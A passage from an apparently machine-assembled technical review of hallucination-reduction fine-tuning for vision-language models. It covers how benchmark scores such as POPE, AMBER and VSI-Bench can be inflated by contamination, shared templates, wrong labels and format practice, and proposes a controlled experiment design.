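FINER-Tuning gained 7.6 points on AMBER but gave only about five fewer hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench. RLAIF-V and REVERSE gained a lot on MMHal-Bench but changed little on AMBER's yes/no questions. Not every method gained most in the format it trained on. HALVA trained on responses, yet it gained most on AMBER and nothing on MMHal-Bench. The MMHal-Bench column is less reliable than the others. Xiao and colleagues had to replace the language model that originally marked this test, and they do not state whether the replacement marked every method in the table.

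### Free descriptions and lost detail

FINER-Tuning's data contain no requests to describe a whole image, so AMBER's description task differs in format from the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often descriptions contained a hallucination and what share of the objects in the image they mentioned.

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.1% → 25.9% | 64.0% → 64.7% |
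| InternVL-3.5-8B | 49.9% → 47.0% | 61.3% → 61.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 57.6% → 54.4% | 68.6% → 68.7% |

Hallucinations became slightly rarer, and the descriptions left out no more than before. InternVL-3.5-14B gained 24 points on FINER's relation questions but still hallucinated in more than half of its descriptions. AMBER has about 1,000 images, so any one of these changes could be due to chance, though all three are in the same direction. Xiao and colleagues do not report this test for LLaVA-1.6, the weakest of their four models.

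Larger reductions can come with a loss of detail, as they did for Compagnoni and colleagues on AMBER, and CHAIR's two rates don't measure this loss. Khayatan and colleagues also report an F1 score. HalluVL-DPO lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 14.8% and raised F1 from 66.8 to 72.8. They don't define this F1, but it usually combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that the caption mentions. If theirs does too, the captions went from mentioning about 55% of the real objects to about 59%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the same calculation gives a rise from 50% to 57%. The captions would then have become more accurate without losing detail, but this isn't transfer to a new format, since 30% of the training mixture consisted of descriptions.

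*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) introduces a metric, HalFscore, that covers attributes and relations as well as objects. GPT-4o breaks a model's caption into small statements, such as "clock, on, wall" or "mirror, is, pink", and does the same with a detailed caption written by a person. It then matches the two sets. If $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the set of concepts in the model's caption and $C_{\text{ref}}$ the set in the human one,

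$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C_{\text{gen}} \cap C_{\text{ref}}|}{|C_{\text{gen}}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C_{\text{gen}} \cap C_{\text{ref}}|}{|C_{\text{ref}}|}$$

and HalFscore combines them in the same way as F1. Suppose that the model's caption has 20 concepts, the human caption has 25, and 12 match. Precision is 60%, recall is 48% and HalFscore is 53.3%. If the model drops ten concepts, half of them correct, 7 of the remaining 10 match. Precision rises to 70%, but recall falls to 28% and HalFscore to 40%.

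The metric treats anything missing from the human caption as a hallucination, so precision understates how much of a caption is true. In one of the paper's examples, a caption described children in the snow as "enjoying themselves", and GPT-4o counted this as an error because the human caption did not mention it. Precision and recall each had a correlation of about 0.8 with human ratings, but the raters judged only four models.

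The paper's method, also called PerturboLLaVA, adds misleading text to a model's ordinary fine-tuning data. For example, a question about the colour of a green banana follows a statement that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The correct answer stays the same, so the model has to rely on the image. GPT-4o wrote such texts for 160,000 of the examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The main version includes a hint that the text is misleading. One variant has only a hint to examine the image, and another has no hint.

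All rows in the next table start from the same kind of model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. MMBench, SEED and CCBench are general tests.

| Training | Captions with an invented object | Precision | Recall | HalFscore | MMBench | SEED | CCBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.3 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 29.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 18.1% | 57.7 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 27.8 |
| PerturboLLaVA, warning | 36.1% | 59.5 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 30.6 |
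| PerturboLLaVA, "examine the image" | 33.6% | 59.6 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| PerturboLLaVA, no hint | 32.3% | 59.7 | 46.1 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 28.8 |

RLAIF-V cut the share of captions with an invented object by two thirds, but precision rose by only 4.4 points. CHAIR does not detect most of the errors a detailed caption can contain. Recall rose slightly, so the gains did not come from leaving details out.

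The three versions of PerturboLLaVA show the trade-off more clearly. With weaker hints, fewer captions contained an invented object, but the captions were also shorter. They were 11% shorter than the original model's with the warning and 22% shorter with no hint. Precision rose only from 59.5 to 59.7. The extra reduction in CHAIR therefore probably came from shorter captions, since a larger share of accurate statements would have raised precision. Recall and HalFscore fell by only a few tenths of a point, which could be noise.

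### Abilities unrelated to hallucination

The same table includes three tests of general ability. RLAIF-V lost 3.6 points on MMBench and 1.6 on CCBench, and stayed level on SEED. PerturboLLaVA with a warning gained on all three tests, but without a hint it fell below the original model on all three. *PerturboLLaVA* attributes the gains to better use of image information. The results support a narrower claim, that strong pressure against hallucination can harm other abilities but moderate pressure need not.

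FINER-Tuning did not lower scores much on any test of general ability that Xiao and colleagues ran. InternVL-3.5-14B's average over six tests rose from 68.0 to 69.4. More than half of this gain came from NaturalBench, where the score rose from 30.7 to 35.5, and most of the rest came from V*, a test of finding small details in large images. Scores for reading text in images (TextVQA) and understanding charts (ChartQA) changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the four models, so the training preserved these abilities, but there is little sign that it improved them.

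A single test accounts for RLAIF-V's lower average on the same six tests, which was 45.7 compared with 46.3 for OmniLMM-12B. RLAIF-V scored 7.5 points lower than OmniLMM-12B on NaturalBench and the same or higher on the other five.

HalluVL-DPO had a clearer cost for one of its two models. The table again shows the weighted version.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MME Perception | 1493 → 1315 | 1702 → 1691 |
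| MME Cognition | 299 → 288 | 604 → 604 |
| ScienceQA, school science questions | 65.5 → 63.0 | 81.1 → 81.4 |
| MM-Vet, open questions | 38.0 → 35.6 | 64.6 → 66.9 |

Khayatan and colleagues write that the method "largely preserves" general performance, which is fair for Qwen2-VL-7B but too generous for LLaVA-1.5, whose MME Perception score fell by 12%. Training on VHTest kept the larger LLaVA-1.5's MME scores within about 2.5% of their original values. MME consists of yes/no questions, so some of the 12% loss may come from LLaVA-1.5's new tendency to answer "no". That tendency can't explain the lower scores on ScienceQA, which is multiple choice, or on MM-Vet, although either of those drops could be due to chance. Antidote, with the settings that Khayatan and colleagues found best, lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME Perception score even further, to 1220. Teaching this older model to reject false premises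 seems to reduce its general performance considerably with either method.

Some researchers avoid fine-tuning and edit a model's weights directly. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, argue that earlier editing methods remove useful information along with the hallucinations, which makes models repetitive and incoherent. They object to fine-tuning because of its cost, so their paper is not evidence that fine-tuning damages general ability.

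Their own method, MPD, starts with a faithful and a hallucinated description of the same image and records the model's internal vectors for each. From the hallucinated vectors $X^-$ it removes everything that lies in the main directions of the faithful ones. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the remainder is

$$\tilde{X} = (I - P)\,X^-$$

MPD then finds the weights most closely aligned with $\tilde{X}$ and removes the $\tilde{X}$ component from them. It leaves the other weights unchanged, which should limit side effects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of short captions with an invented object fell from 20.4% to 12.8%.

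Zhu and colleagues state that MPD keeps 97.4% of general generative capability, as measured on LLaVA-Bench and MME, but the published scores do not support this description. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions that GPT-4V grades, all three edited models scored higher than the originals. The 97.4% figure does match LLaVA-1.5's result on BLEU, which measures how far a caption's wording overlaps with reference captions and which fell from 15.72 to 15.31. The earlier editing method Nullu scored 15.69, so it preserved more than MPD on this measure. Zhu and colleagues also used only the four parts of MME most closely related to hallucination, which leave out its tests of translation, calculation and code.

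## How scores can rise while hallucination does not fall

Score inflation is a rise in a benchmark score that exceeds any rise in the underlying ability. A hallucination benchmark works only if its questions are new to the model, their answers depend on the image, and the official labels are right. Ordinary training data or labelling mistakes can break any of these conditions, so scores can inflate without anyone cheating.

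### Training on the test items

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the clearest case in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar, a multiple-choice test whose builders tried to keep only questions that require the image, and then tested both models on the same questions.

To distinguish memorized answers from answers based on the image, they also made an altered version of the test. For each question, they chose a different option as the new correct answer, and GPT-4o described a version of the image in which that answer would be true. An image generator then redrew the image from this description while keeping its outlines. In one example, a speed limit sign changes from 35 to 45. People discarded every image that left the answer unclear, leaving about a third of MMStar's 1,500 questions.

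| Model and training on MMStar | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| one epoch, language model only | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| three epochs, language model only | 99.0% | 56.0% |
| three epochs, LoRA | 96.0% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| three epochs, LoRA | 54.3% | 38.2% |

Before training, both models did better on the altered questions than on the originals. The altered questions are easier, probably because GPT-4o's descriptions emphasise the relevant detail. After training, the models did better on the originals. A single epoch added 28 points to Qwen2-VL's score on the original questions, but Park and colleagues had set the learning rate high enough to guarantee inflated scores, so a normal run might memorise less. The drop in score on the altered images also overstates the damage to the model's vision, because a remembered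 answer is always wrong for an altered image.

The fine-tuning experiments in the earlier sections did not train on their test items, so these figures are a worst case for them. Subtler kinds of leakage could still affect their results.

### Shared image collections

Tests built on COCO are especially vulnerable to score gains that do not reflect less hallucination. POPE, HalluScope, half of FINER, nearly all of PhD and the usual CHAIR tests use COCO photographs. COCO is also standard training data for multimodal models, and training on its captions may raise a POPE score even when the model has not seen the test images.

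Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, measured how much a model's score can rise when it has learned a benchmark's wording. Their tool, MM-Detect, shows the model an image and its caption with one word hidden, and asks for the missing word. It then repeats the test after rewording the caption by translating it into Chinese and back. A model that relies on the image should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has learned the original wording should do worse on the second.

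Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without COCO's training captions and tested both versions on captions of validation images. Training on the captions raised the share of correct guesses from 32.5% to 38.1% when the test captions kept their original wording, but only from 31.9% to 34.9% when they were reworded. Nearly half of the gain therefore depended on the phrasing. Since the test captions were not in the training data, the model had probably learned how COCO's annotators write. Searching the training data for exact copies of test items would not find this kind of leakage.

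MM-Detect is less convincing as a way to diagnose finished models. Song and colleagues ran it on 12 of them, and the largest drop on COCO captions was GPT-4o's, from 58.1% to 54.4%, which they classify as partial leakage. But GPT-4o's answers went from right to wrong on 231 of the 1,000 captions, so they went from wrong to right on 194. By McNemar's test, used earlier for VHTest, this difference is not significant at the 5% level (the statistic is about 3.2). The public version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training data also include COCO captions, dropped by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.2 for the copy that Song and colleagues trained.

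MM-Detect checks multiple-choice tests for contamination by shuffling the answer options, on the theory that a contaminated model has memorized their order. When Song and colleagues added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to LLaVA-1.5's training data, accuracy rose by an average of 9 points, and about 6 of those points remained after shuffling. The model had evidently memorized more than the answer's position, so the check missed most of the leak. Park and colleagues also found option shuffling unreliable on the models they had contaminated.

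### Shared scenes, templates and generators

Questions about the same image can leak information about one another. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* using VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of rooms. They trained a simple classifier on text features from some of the questions and tested it on the others. It scored 43.0 when questions about the same scene could appear in both the training and test sets, and 38.8 when they could not. The classifier received no video, so the 4.2-point difference came from regularities among questions about the same room.

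Shared templates had a much larger effect. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's own templates to generate 10,000 new questions about rooms from the training splits of the benchmark's source datasets. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on these questions, then tested it with and without the video.

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 |
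| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 |

The right-hand column shows that the model could have made most of the gain in the left-hand column by learning how the answers are distributed. For example, more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". The left-hand column alone is therefore not good evidence of a large improvement in spatial vision. The advantage of having the video grew by only 1.6 points. This doesn't mean that 92% of the improvement had nothing to do with vision, because the two gains may come from different questions.

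VSI-Bench does not measure hallucination, but its training set is related to its test in the same way that FINER-Tuning's data are related to FINER, except that Xiao and colleagues took safeguards with FINER-Tuning. They did not, however, report results from a matching test with the images removed.

A shared judge could also inflate scores, as with GPT-4 and LRV-Instruction. A shared generator could too, because if one language model writes the false details for both the training set and the test, the trained model may learn which details that generator tends to produce. The size of either effect is unknown because the experiments with a shared generator or judge also share images or templates.

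### Answering without looking

The text of some benchmarks gives away answers even to a model that has not trained on related data. The usual check is a blind test, in which a model answers the questions without the images. Brown and colleagues argue that this misses patterns a model could learn from the test set itself. They propose that designers train a text-only model on the test set before releasing the benchmark.

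Brown and colleagues randomly split the test questions into five parts. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and correct answers in four parts, then test it on the fifth. After five rounds, the model has answered every question without having trained on it. They compare its score with the same model's score before this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

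| Benchmark | Text-only model, untrained | After training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The two tests with questions generated from templates, CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, have the largest learnable shortcuts. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on the college-level questions in MMMU, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

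A low result from this check doesn't prove a test is safe, because a stronger text-only model might find more. The results also vary between runs. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points.

POPE's popular version, which Brown and colleagues did not test, has a built-in shortcut. Its negative questions name only frequent objects, so the answer to any question about a rare object, such as a toaster, is "yes". Training on questions made by the same method would teach a model to give that answer without using the image.

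Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, report the most striking case of answering from text, the chest X-ray result mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model, with LoRA for three epochs on 100,000 of the roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions in ReXVQA. They chose this model because it was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it was unlikely to have already been trained on the questions. On the held-out test, it outscored the leading multimodal models and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

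This result is strong evidence that the wording and structure of ReXVQA's questions reveal many of the answers. It is much weaker evidence about the lower-ranked models and doctors, because they had not trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. They may have used the X-rays throughout.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without any such training. When the researchers left out the images without warning, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail, a behaviour the researchers call a mirage. These percentages are not corrected for guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions, so a model with a normal accuracy of 75% would keep two thirds of it by guessing at random.

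In blind tests on three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Designers who screen questions with such a prompt may therefore underestimate how many a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, because removing the questions a model guesses correctly without the image leaves those on which its guess is misleading. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the cleaned scores as comparisons between the chosen models, not as absolute measures.

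Some medical tests are harder to answer from text alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several models on 2,548 questions about chest X-rays. The text-only version of MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical language model, scored 55.3%, only about three points more than a model would get by always answering "no". The best multimodal model scored 68.8%. However, MedGemma had not been trained on the test's own questions, while the small model did so well on ReXVQA because of such training.

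### Wrong labels

A model can also raise its score by matching a benchmark's wrong labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 POPE images and agree on a new label for every question. They marked a case as ambiguous when the answer depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

| Original label | POPE version | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | all three | 9.3% | 13.8% |
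| "No" | random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No" | popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No" | adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

COCO's annotators often mistook one object for another that it resembled or suggested, labelling a scooter as a motorcycle, or a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. They less often missed an object, such as a person behind glass. Wrong "yes" labels matter most for a hallucination test, because they reward a model for reporting an object that is not there.

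Suppose a test has ten questions, and two of its five "yes" labels are wrong. Model A correctly identifies what is in every image. Model B has learned the annotators' habits and also reports a chair that isn't in the image.

| Objects asked about | Really there? | Official label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (a mouse and keyboard) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Motorcycle (a scooter) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
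| Three ordinary objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chair | No | No | No | Yes |
| Four other objects | No | No | No | No |

Model A hallucinates nothing and scores 8 out of 10, while model B hallucinates three times and scores 9. The official F1, which most papers report for POPE, widens the gap to 75% for model A and 91% for model B.

The share of wrong labels in POPE is smaller than in this example, but large enough to change the results. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and re-ranked 17 models by average F1. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth.

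The published counts show part of the reason. On the random version, InternVL2.5-26B had 60 false "yes" answers under the old labels and 111 under the new ones, so it had answered "yes" to at least 51 of the roughly 140 questions wrongly labelled "yes". Ovis2-4B, which came first in the new ranking, went from 24 to 49, so it had answered "yes" to at most 49 of them. This doesn't prove that InternVL2.5-26B learned COCO's labelling patterns. It also answers "yes" more readily in general, and POPE's wrong "yes" labels count some of those answers as correct.

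Fine-tuning on COCO labels could directly teach a model the labeling habits behind POPE, whose labels also come from COCO. If so, scores should rise more on POPE than on RePOPE, which corrects POPE's labels. FINER-Tuning used no COCO images, and three of its four models gained more on RePOPE.

### Practice on the format of the task

Even with clean labels and no leakage, a model may score higher simply because it has been trained on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that such training confounds comparisons between language models. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, so that any remaining differences can't come from unequal training on the task.

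*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies this idea with much less data. Each model trains on one example from the benchmark and then practises on the remaining questions through reinforcement learning, with no separate training set. The paper compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. Models often ranked differently on the two sets before the practice, and the rankings agreed much better afterwards. The two sets test nearly the same skill and should rank models similarly, so this suggests that unequal familiarity with the tasks had distorted the original rankings.

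One defense of fine-tuning is that it may reveal an ability the model already had. A model that understands a picture but answers in the wrong form gets no credit until it learns the right form, and its higher score afterwards is more accurate. The result with a single training example is consistent with this defense, since one example can hardly teach a model mathematics. So is the LXMERT result, in which the model could answer the parts of a complex question before it learned to answer the whole question.

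Learning the answer format can also raise the score of a model that has no relevant ability. Brown and colleagues tested a text-only model on CV-Bench without giving it any images. Before training, it often began its answer with a word when the test required a letter. They gave such answers the credit that a random guess would earn, and found that training raised the score by 13.1 points. If they had marked those answers wrong, the gain would have appeared to be 18.4 points, so the format alone could account for about five points.

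Whether practice inflates a score depends on the claim being made. Letting a model practise first is reasonable when the aim is to measure what it can do. But a claim that training made the model hallucinate less needs evidence of improvement on the questions people actually ask, which are rarely multiple choice. The remedy of equal practice would also have to be adapted, because giving the original model the same hallucination data would leave no difference in training to compare. The original model would instead need to practise the same format on questions unrelated to hallucination.

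### Saturated tests

These distortions matter more as models make fewer real errors on a test. *PhD* (Liu et al.) compares successive versions of the LLaVA models on POPE, AMBER and its own benchmark.

| Model | POPE | AMBER | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.265 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.423 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.488 |
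| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.812 |

Most of the progress on POPE came in one step, from LLaVA-1.1 to LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.6, an open model, appeared in January 2024, when POPE was at most about a year old, and scored within two points of what GPT-4o would later reach. On PhD, GPT-4o scored almost twice as high as LLaVA-1.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that the older tests made open models look much closer to GPT-4o than they were.

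Part of the wider gap comes from what PhD measures. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero. Many of its questions follow a passage of misleading text. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.443 on questions without such a passage and 0.011 when the passage contradicted the image. PhD therefore separates the models partly by testing whether they trust the image over the text, which POPE does not test. GPT-4o is the newest model in the comparison, and it answered only a random sample of 2,000 questions, so the table does not show how much current models could still improve on PhD.

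Even with corrected labels, POPE leaves little room for scores to improve. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still answer more than 90% of both the positive and negative questions correctly, and recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B.

On POPE's random version, InternVL2.5-78B said "yes" to only 12 of the 1,500 objects labelled absent, so fine-tuning could remove at most 12 hallucinations. It also said "no" to 254 objects labelled present. According to the relabelling, at most 69 of these were clearly in the image, and the other 185 or more were absent or ambiguous. The easiest way to raise the model's POPE score would be to train it to say "yes" to those absent or ambiguous objects.

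## Experiments that tell real improvement from a better score

Leaked images, repeated templates and wrong labels can all raise a hallucination score, so a single before-and-after comparison can't show why it rose. Researchers working on text-only models ran into this problem earlier. Some trained a model on a small number of examples from a difficult test and checked how its other scores changed. Others trained on part of a test and held out whole kinds of question.

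### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied challenge datasets, whose examples contain changes that make models fail but hardly trouble people. The model itself may be at fault, or its training data may simply have contained nothing similar. To find out, they took models trained on an ordinary dataset, trained them further on up to 1,000 challenge examples, and tested them again on both kinds of data. They distinguish three outcomes:

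1. The gap closes and the ordinary score holds. The original training data lacked variety, and the model could learn what was missing.
2. Neither score changes. The model has a weakness that a little training can't repair.
3. The ordinary score falls. The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has a different mix of answers or a telltale pattern.

Five of the six challenge sets concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One set added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, because models tended to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, the ESIM model closed over 90% of the gap and kept its score on the ordinary test. The set with misspelled words gave the second outcome. Fine-tuning helped little, even for a version of ESIM that reads individual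 letters.

The numerical reasoning set gave the third result. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its score on the ordinary test fell substantially. It probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples, and it didn't need to, because three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of that dataset correctly. The sixth set added a misleading sentence to reading passages. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed about 60% of the gap for BiDAF and lowered its score on the ordinary test by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so BiDAF could learn to ignore the end of the passage.

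Even the first outcome is weak evidence of understanding. ESIM could close the negation gap by ignoring one fixed phrase, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith conclude that this set exposed an omission in the training data rather than an inability to handle meaning. The third outcome also appeared later in *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), where training a model on 100 to 300 altered statements about tables improved its scores on altered statements and lowered them on the original tests.

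### The three outcomes applied to VHTest and VHExpansion

LLaVA-1.5 has no single ordinary test to compare with these benchmarks, so the comparison must use MME instead, along with POPE for VHTest.

| Training data | Target test | Other tests | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHTest, open questions | 0.229 → 0.296 | POPE −1.1 points; MME +1.7% and −2.4% | 1 or 2 |
| 200 original POPE items | 0.180 → 0.189 | MME −0.2% and −2.4% | 2 |
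| POPE items enlarged by VHExpansion | 0.180 → 0.711 | MME −1.7% and −3.4% | 1, perhaps 3 |
| VHTest items enlarged by VHExpansion | 0.206 → 0.225 | the same MME totals | 2, perhaps 3 |

The two POPE rows show that the second outcome can be misleading. Under the scheme, the flat score after training on 200 original items would indicate a weakness in the model, but the result with the enlarged set shows that the model could adapt. The first set may have been too small, a risk that Liu, Schwartz and Smith reduce by trying several sizes.

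The scheme also does not settle whether the enlarged POPE items improved the model's vision or only its reading of negated questions. The VHTest gain is uncertain enough to fit either of the first two outcomes, and no rule sets how far MME must fall before the third applies. Liu, Schwartz and Smith warn that if nearly all the challenge examples have the same answer, the model will simply learn to give that answer. This warning fits the LRV-Instruction results.

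### Holding out whole functions

Inoculation trains and tests a model on the same kinds of example. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tested models on kinds they had left out of training. HateCheck is a test suite for programs that detect hate speech, with 3,728 short texts covering 29 functions in 11 classes. The negation class, for example, includes the function of recognising hate expressed by negating a positive statement. Training on all but one function improved accuracy on the one left out. When a whole class was left out, accuracy on it fell slightly, possibly by chance. Scores on ordinary hate speech data clearly fell.

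Their larger study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), covers three tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, recognising questions with the same meaning, and reading comprehension. It also holds out whole types of test from training. One type has a correct answer, another requires only that the model's answer stay the same after a harmless change such as a typo, and a third requires the answer to move in a given direction. The table gives results for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test-suite examples. Each figure is the harmonic mean of the score on the ordinary test and the pass rate on the suite.

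| Task | No suite training | Same functions | New functions | New classes | New test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Same meaning | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The pass rates for reading comprehension can be calculated from these figures by assuming that the ordinary score stayed at the published 83.4% throughout. The model passed about 56% of the suite before training on it and 97% afterwards. It passed about 58% for functions missing from the training data and about 51% for missing classes. Holding out only individual items would therefore have shown a gain of about 41 points, even though the gain on new functions was between one and two points.

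Training on the suite alone reduced the share of exactly correct answers on the ordinary reading comprehension test from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, which passes any test that only requires the answer not to change. Answering "no" to every question is the same kind of shortcut for a multimodal model.

Held-out functions can also make a model look worse than it is. Swapping the names preserves the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" but changes that of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" A model trained on one pattern wrongly applies its rule to the other. The same could happen if a hallucination experiment trained a model on questions about absent objects and held out questions about present ones, so each held-out kind of question needs both "yes" and "no" answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training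 on such suites with current methods and present their own as a way to measure progress.

### A model experiment

Imagine a benchmark with 2,000 photographs and six yes/no questions about each, one apiece on existence, colour, shape, number, position and written text. Half the answers to each kind of question are "yes". The researcher reserves 1,000 photographs for testing and picks four of the six kinds for training. The other 1,000 photographs then supply 4,000 questions, of which 3,000 go into training. This leaves four tests at growing distances from the training data:

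| Test | Questions | New to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | 1,000 | the question |
| Held-out images | 4,000 | the question and the photograph |
| Held-out kinds | 2,000 | the question, the photograph and the kind of question |
| A second benchmark | all of them | the photographs, the wording and the method of construction |

The researcher repeats the training three times, holding out a different pair of kinds each time, so that every kind is held out once. The near tests help interpret the far ones. As *GDPevo* points out, if training and test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement shows only that the training offered nothing to transfer.

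A control arm trains the same model on 3,000 ordinary yes/no questions about other photographs, with the same balance of answers, loss and number of steps. The gain that matters is the difference between the two trained models' scores, because it excludes improvement that any practice with yes/no questions would bring. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that fine-tuned versions of a mathematics model outscored the original by an average of 27 percentage points. Almost all of this lead vanished once every model had practised the task, although one version trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead. The same paper found that accuracy on one test varied by more than 16 points depending on where the 1,000 practice examples came from. A single control set could therefore be misleading, and using two from different sources would be safer.

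In a text-only arm, the model is trained on the benchmark's questions with a blank image in place of each photograph, and tested with blank images too. Any gain comes from the wording. As with VSI-Bench, researchers can't simply subtract this gain from the main result. A better precaution is to ask every question about two photographs, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". A model that relies on the text alone then gets exactly half the answers right.

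For each yes/no test, the researcher should report the rate of "yes" answers for present and absent things, along with sensitivity and response bias. With 2,000 questions of each kind, a difference in sensitivity of about 0.15 is about the smallest that can be told apart from chance. The researcher also has each model describe 500 of the reserved photographs. Raters who don't know which model wrote a description count its false statements and record what share of the visible objects it mentions. ODE shows why both formats are necessary. Its training improved LLaVA-1.5's descriptions but also made the model answer "no" more often to questions about attributes.

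Choosing the learning rate and training length requires a separate set of questions, because all these tests are reserved for the final comparison. Zhongye Liu and colleagues chose VHExpansion's learning rate for its balance of scores on MMVP and MME. They had no separate items for this choice because they had put every item left over from training into the final test.

Finally, every arm needs several training runs with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two arms with one run each has a standard error of 1.4 points from this source alone, and adding test questions does not reduce it. With five runs per arm, it falls to 0.6 points. Comparing control runs with each other also tests the analysis itself. If the analysis often finds an "improvement" between them, it is too sensitive to noise. *A Calibrated Instrument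 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

Several patterns of results would count against a claim of fewer hallucinations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The control arm gains as much | practice with the format |
| The text-only arm gains as much | patterns in the wording |
| Only held-out items improve | memory of the training photographs |
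| Held-out images improve, held-out kinds do not | a narrow skill, real but limited |
| Accuracy rises, sensitivity does not | a shift in response bias |
| Yes/no answers improve, descriptions do not | a gain tied to the question format |

Training the models would take much less time than writing the questions. Five seeds for each main and text-only version and for each of two control sets make 40 runs, which would take under 40 hours on one GPU at the speed of the VHTest experiment. Writing 12,000 questions at VHTest's rate of four an hour would take 3,000 hours.

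### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Take the gain on VHTest's yes/no questions, from 0.557 to 0.588. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning that if the gain is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it significant at the 5% level. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per model is

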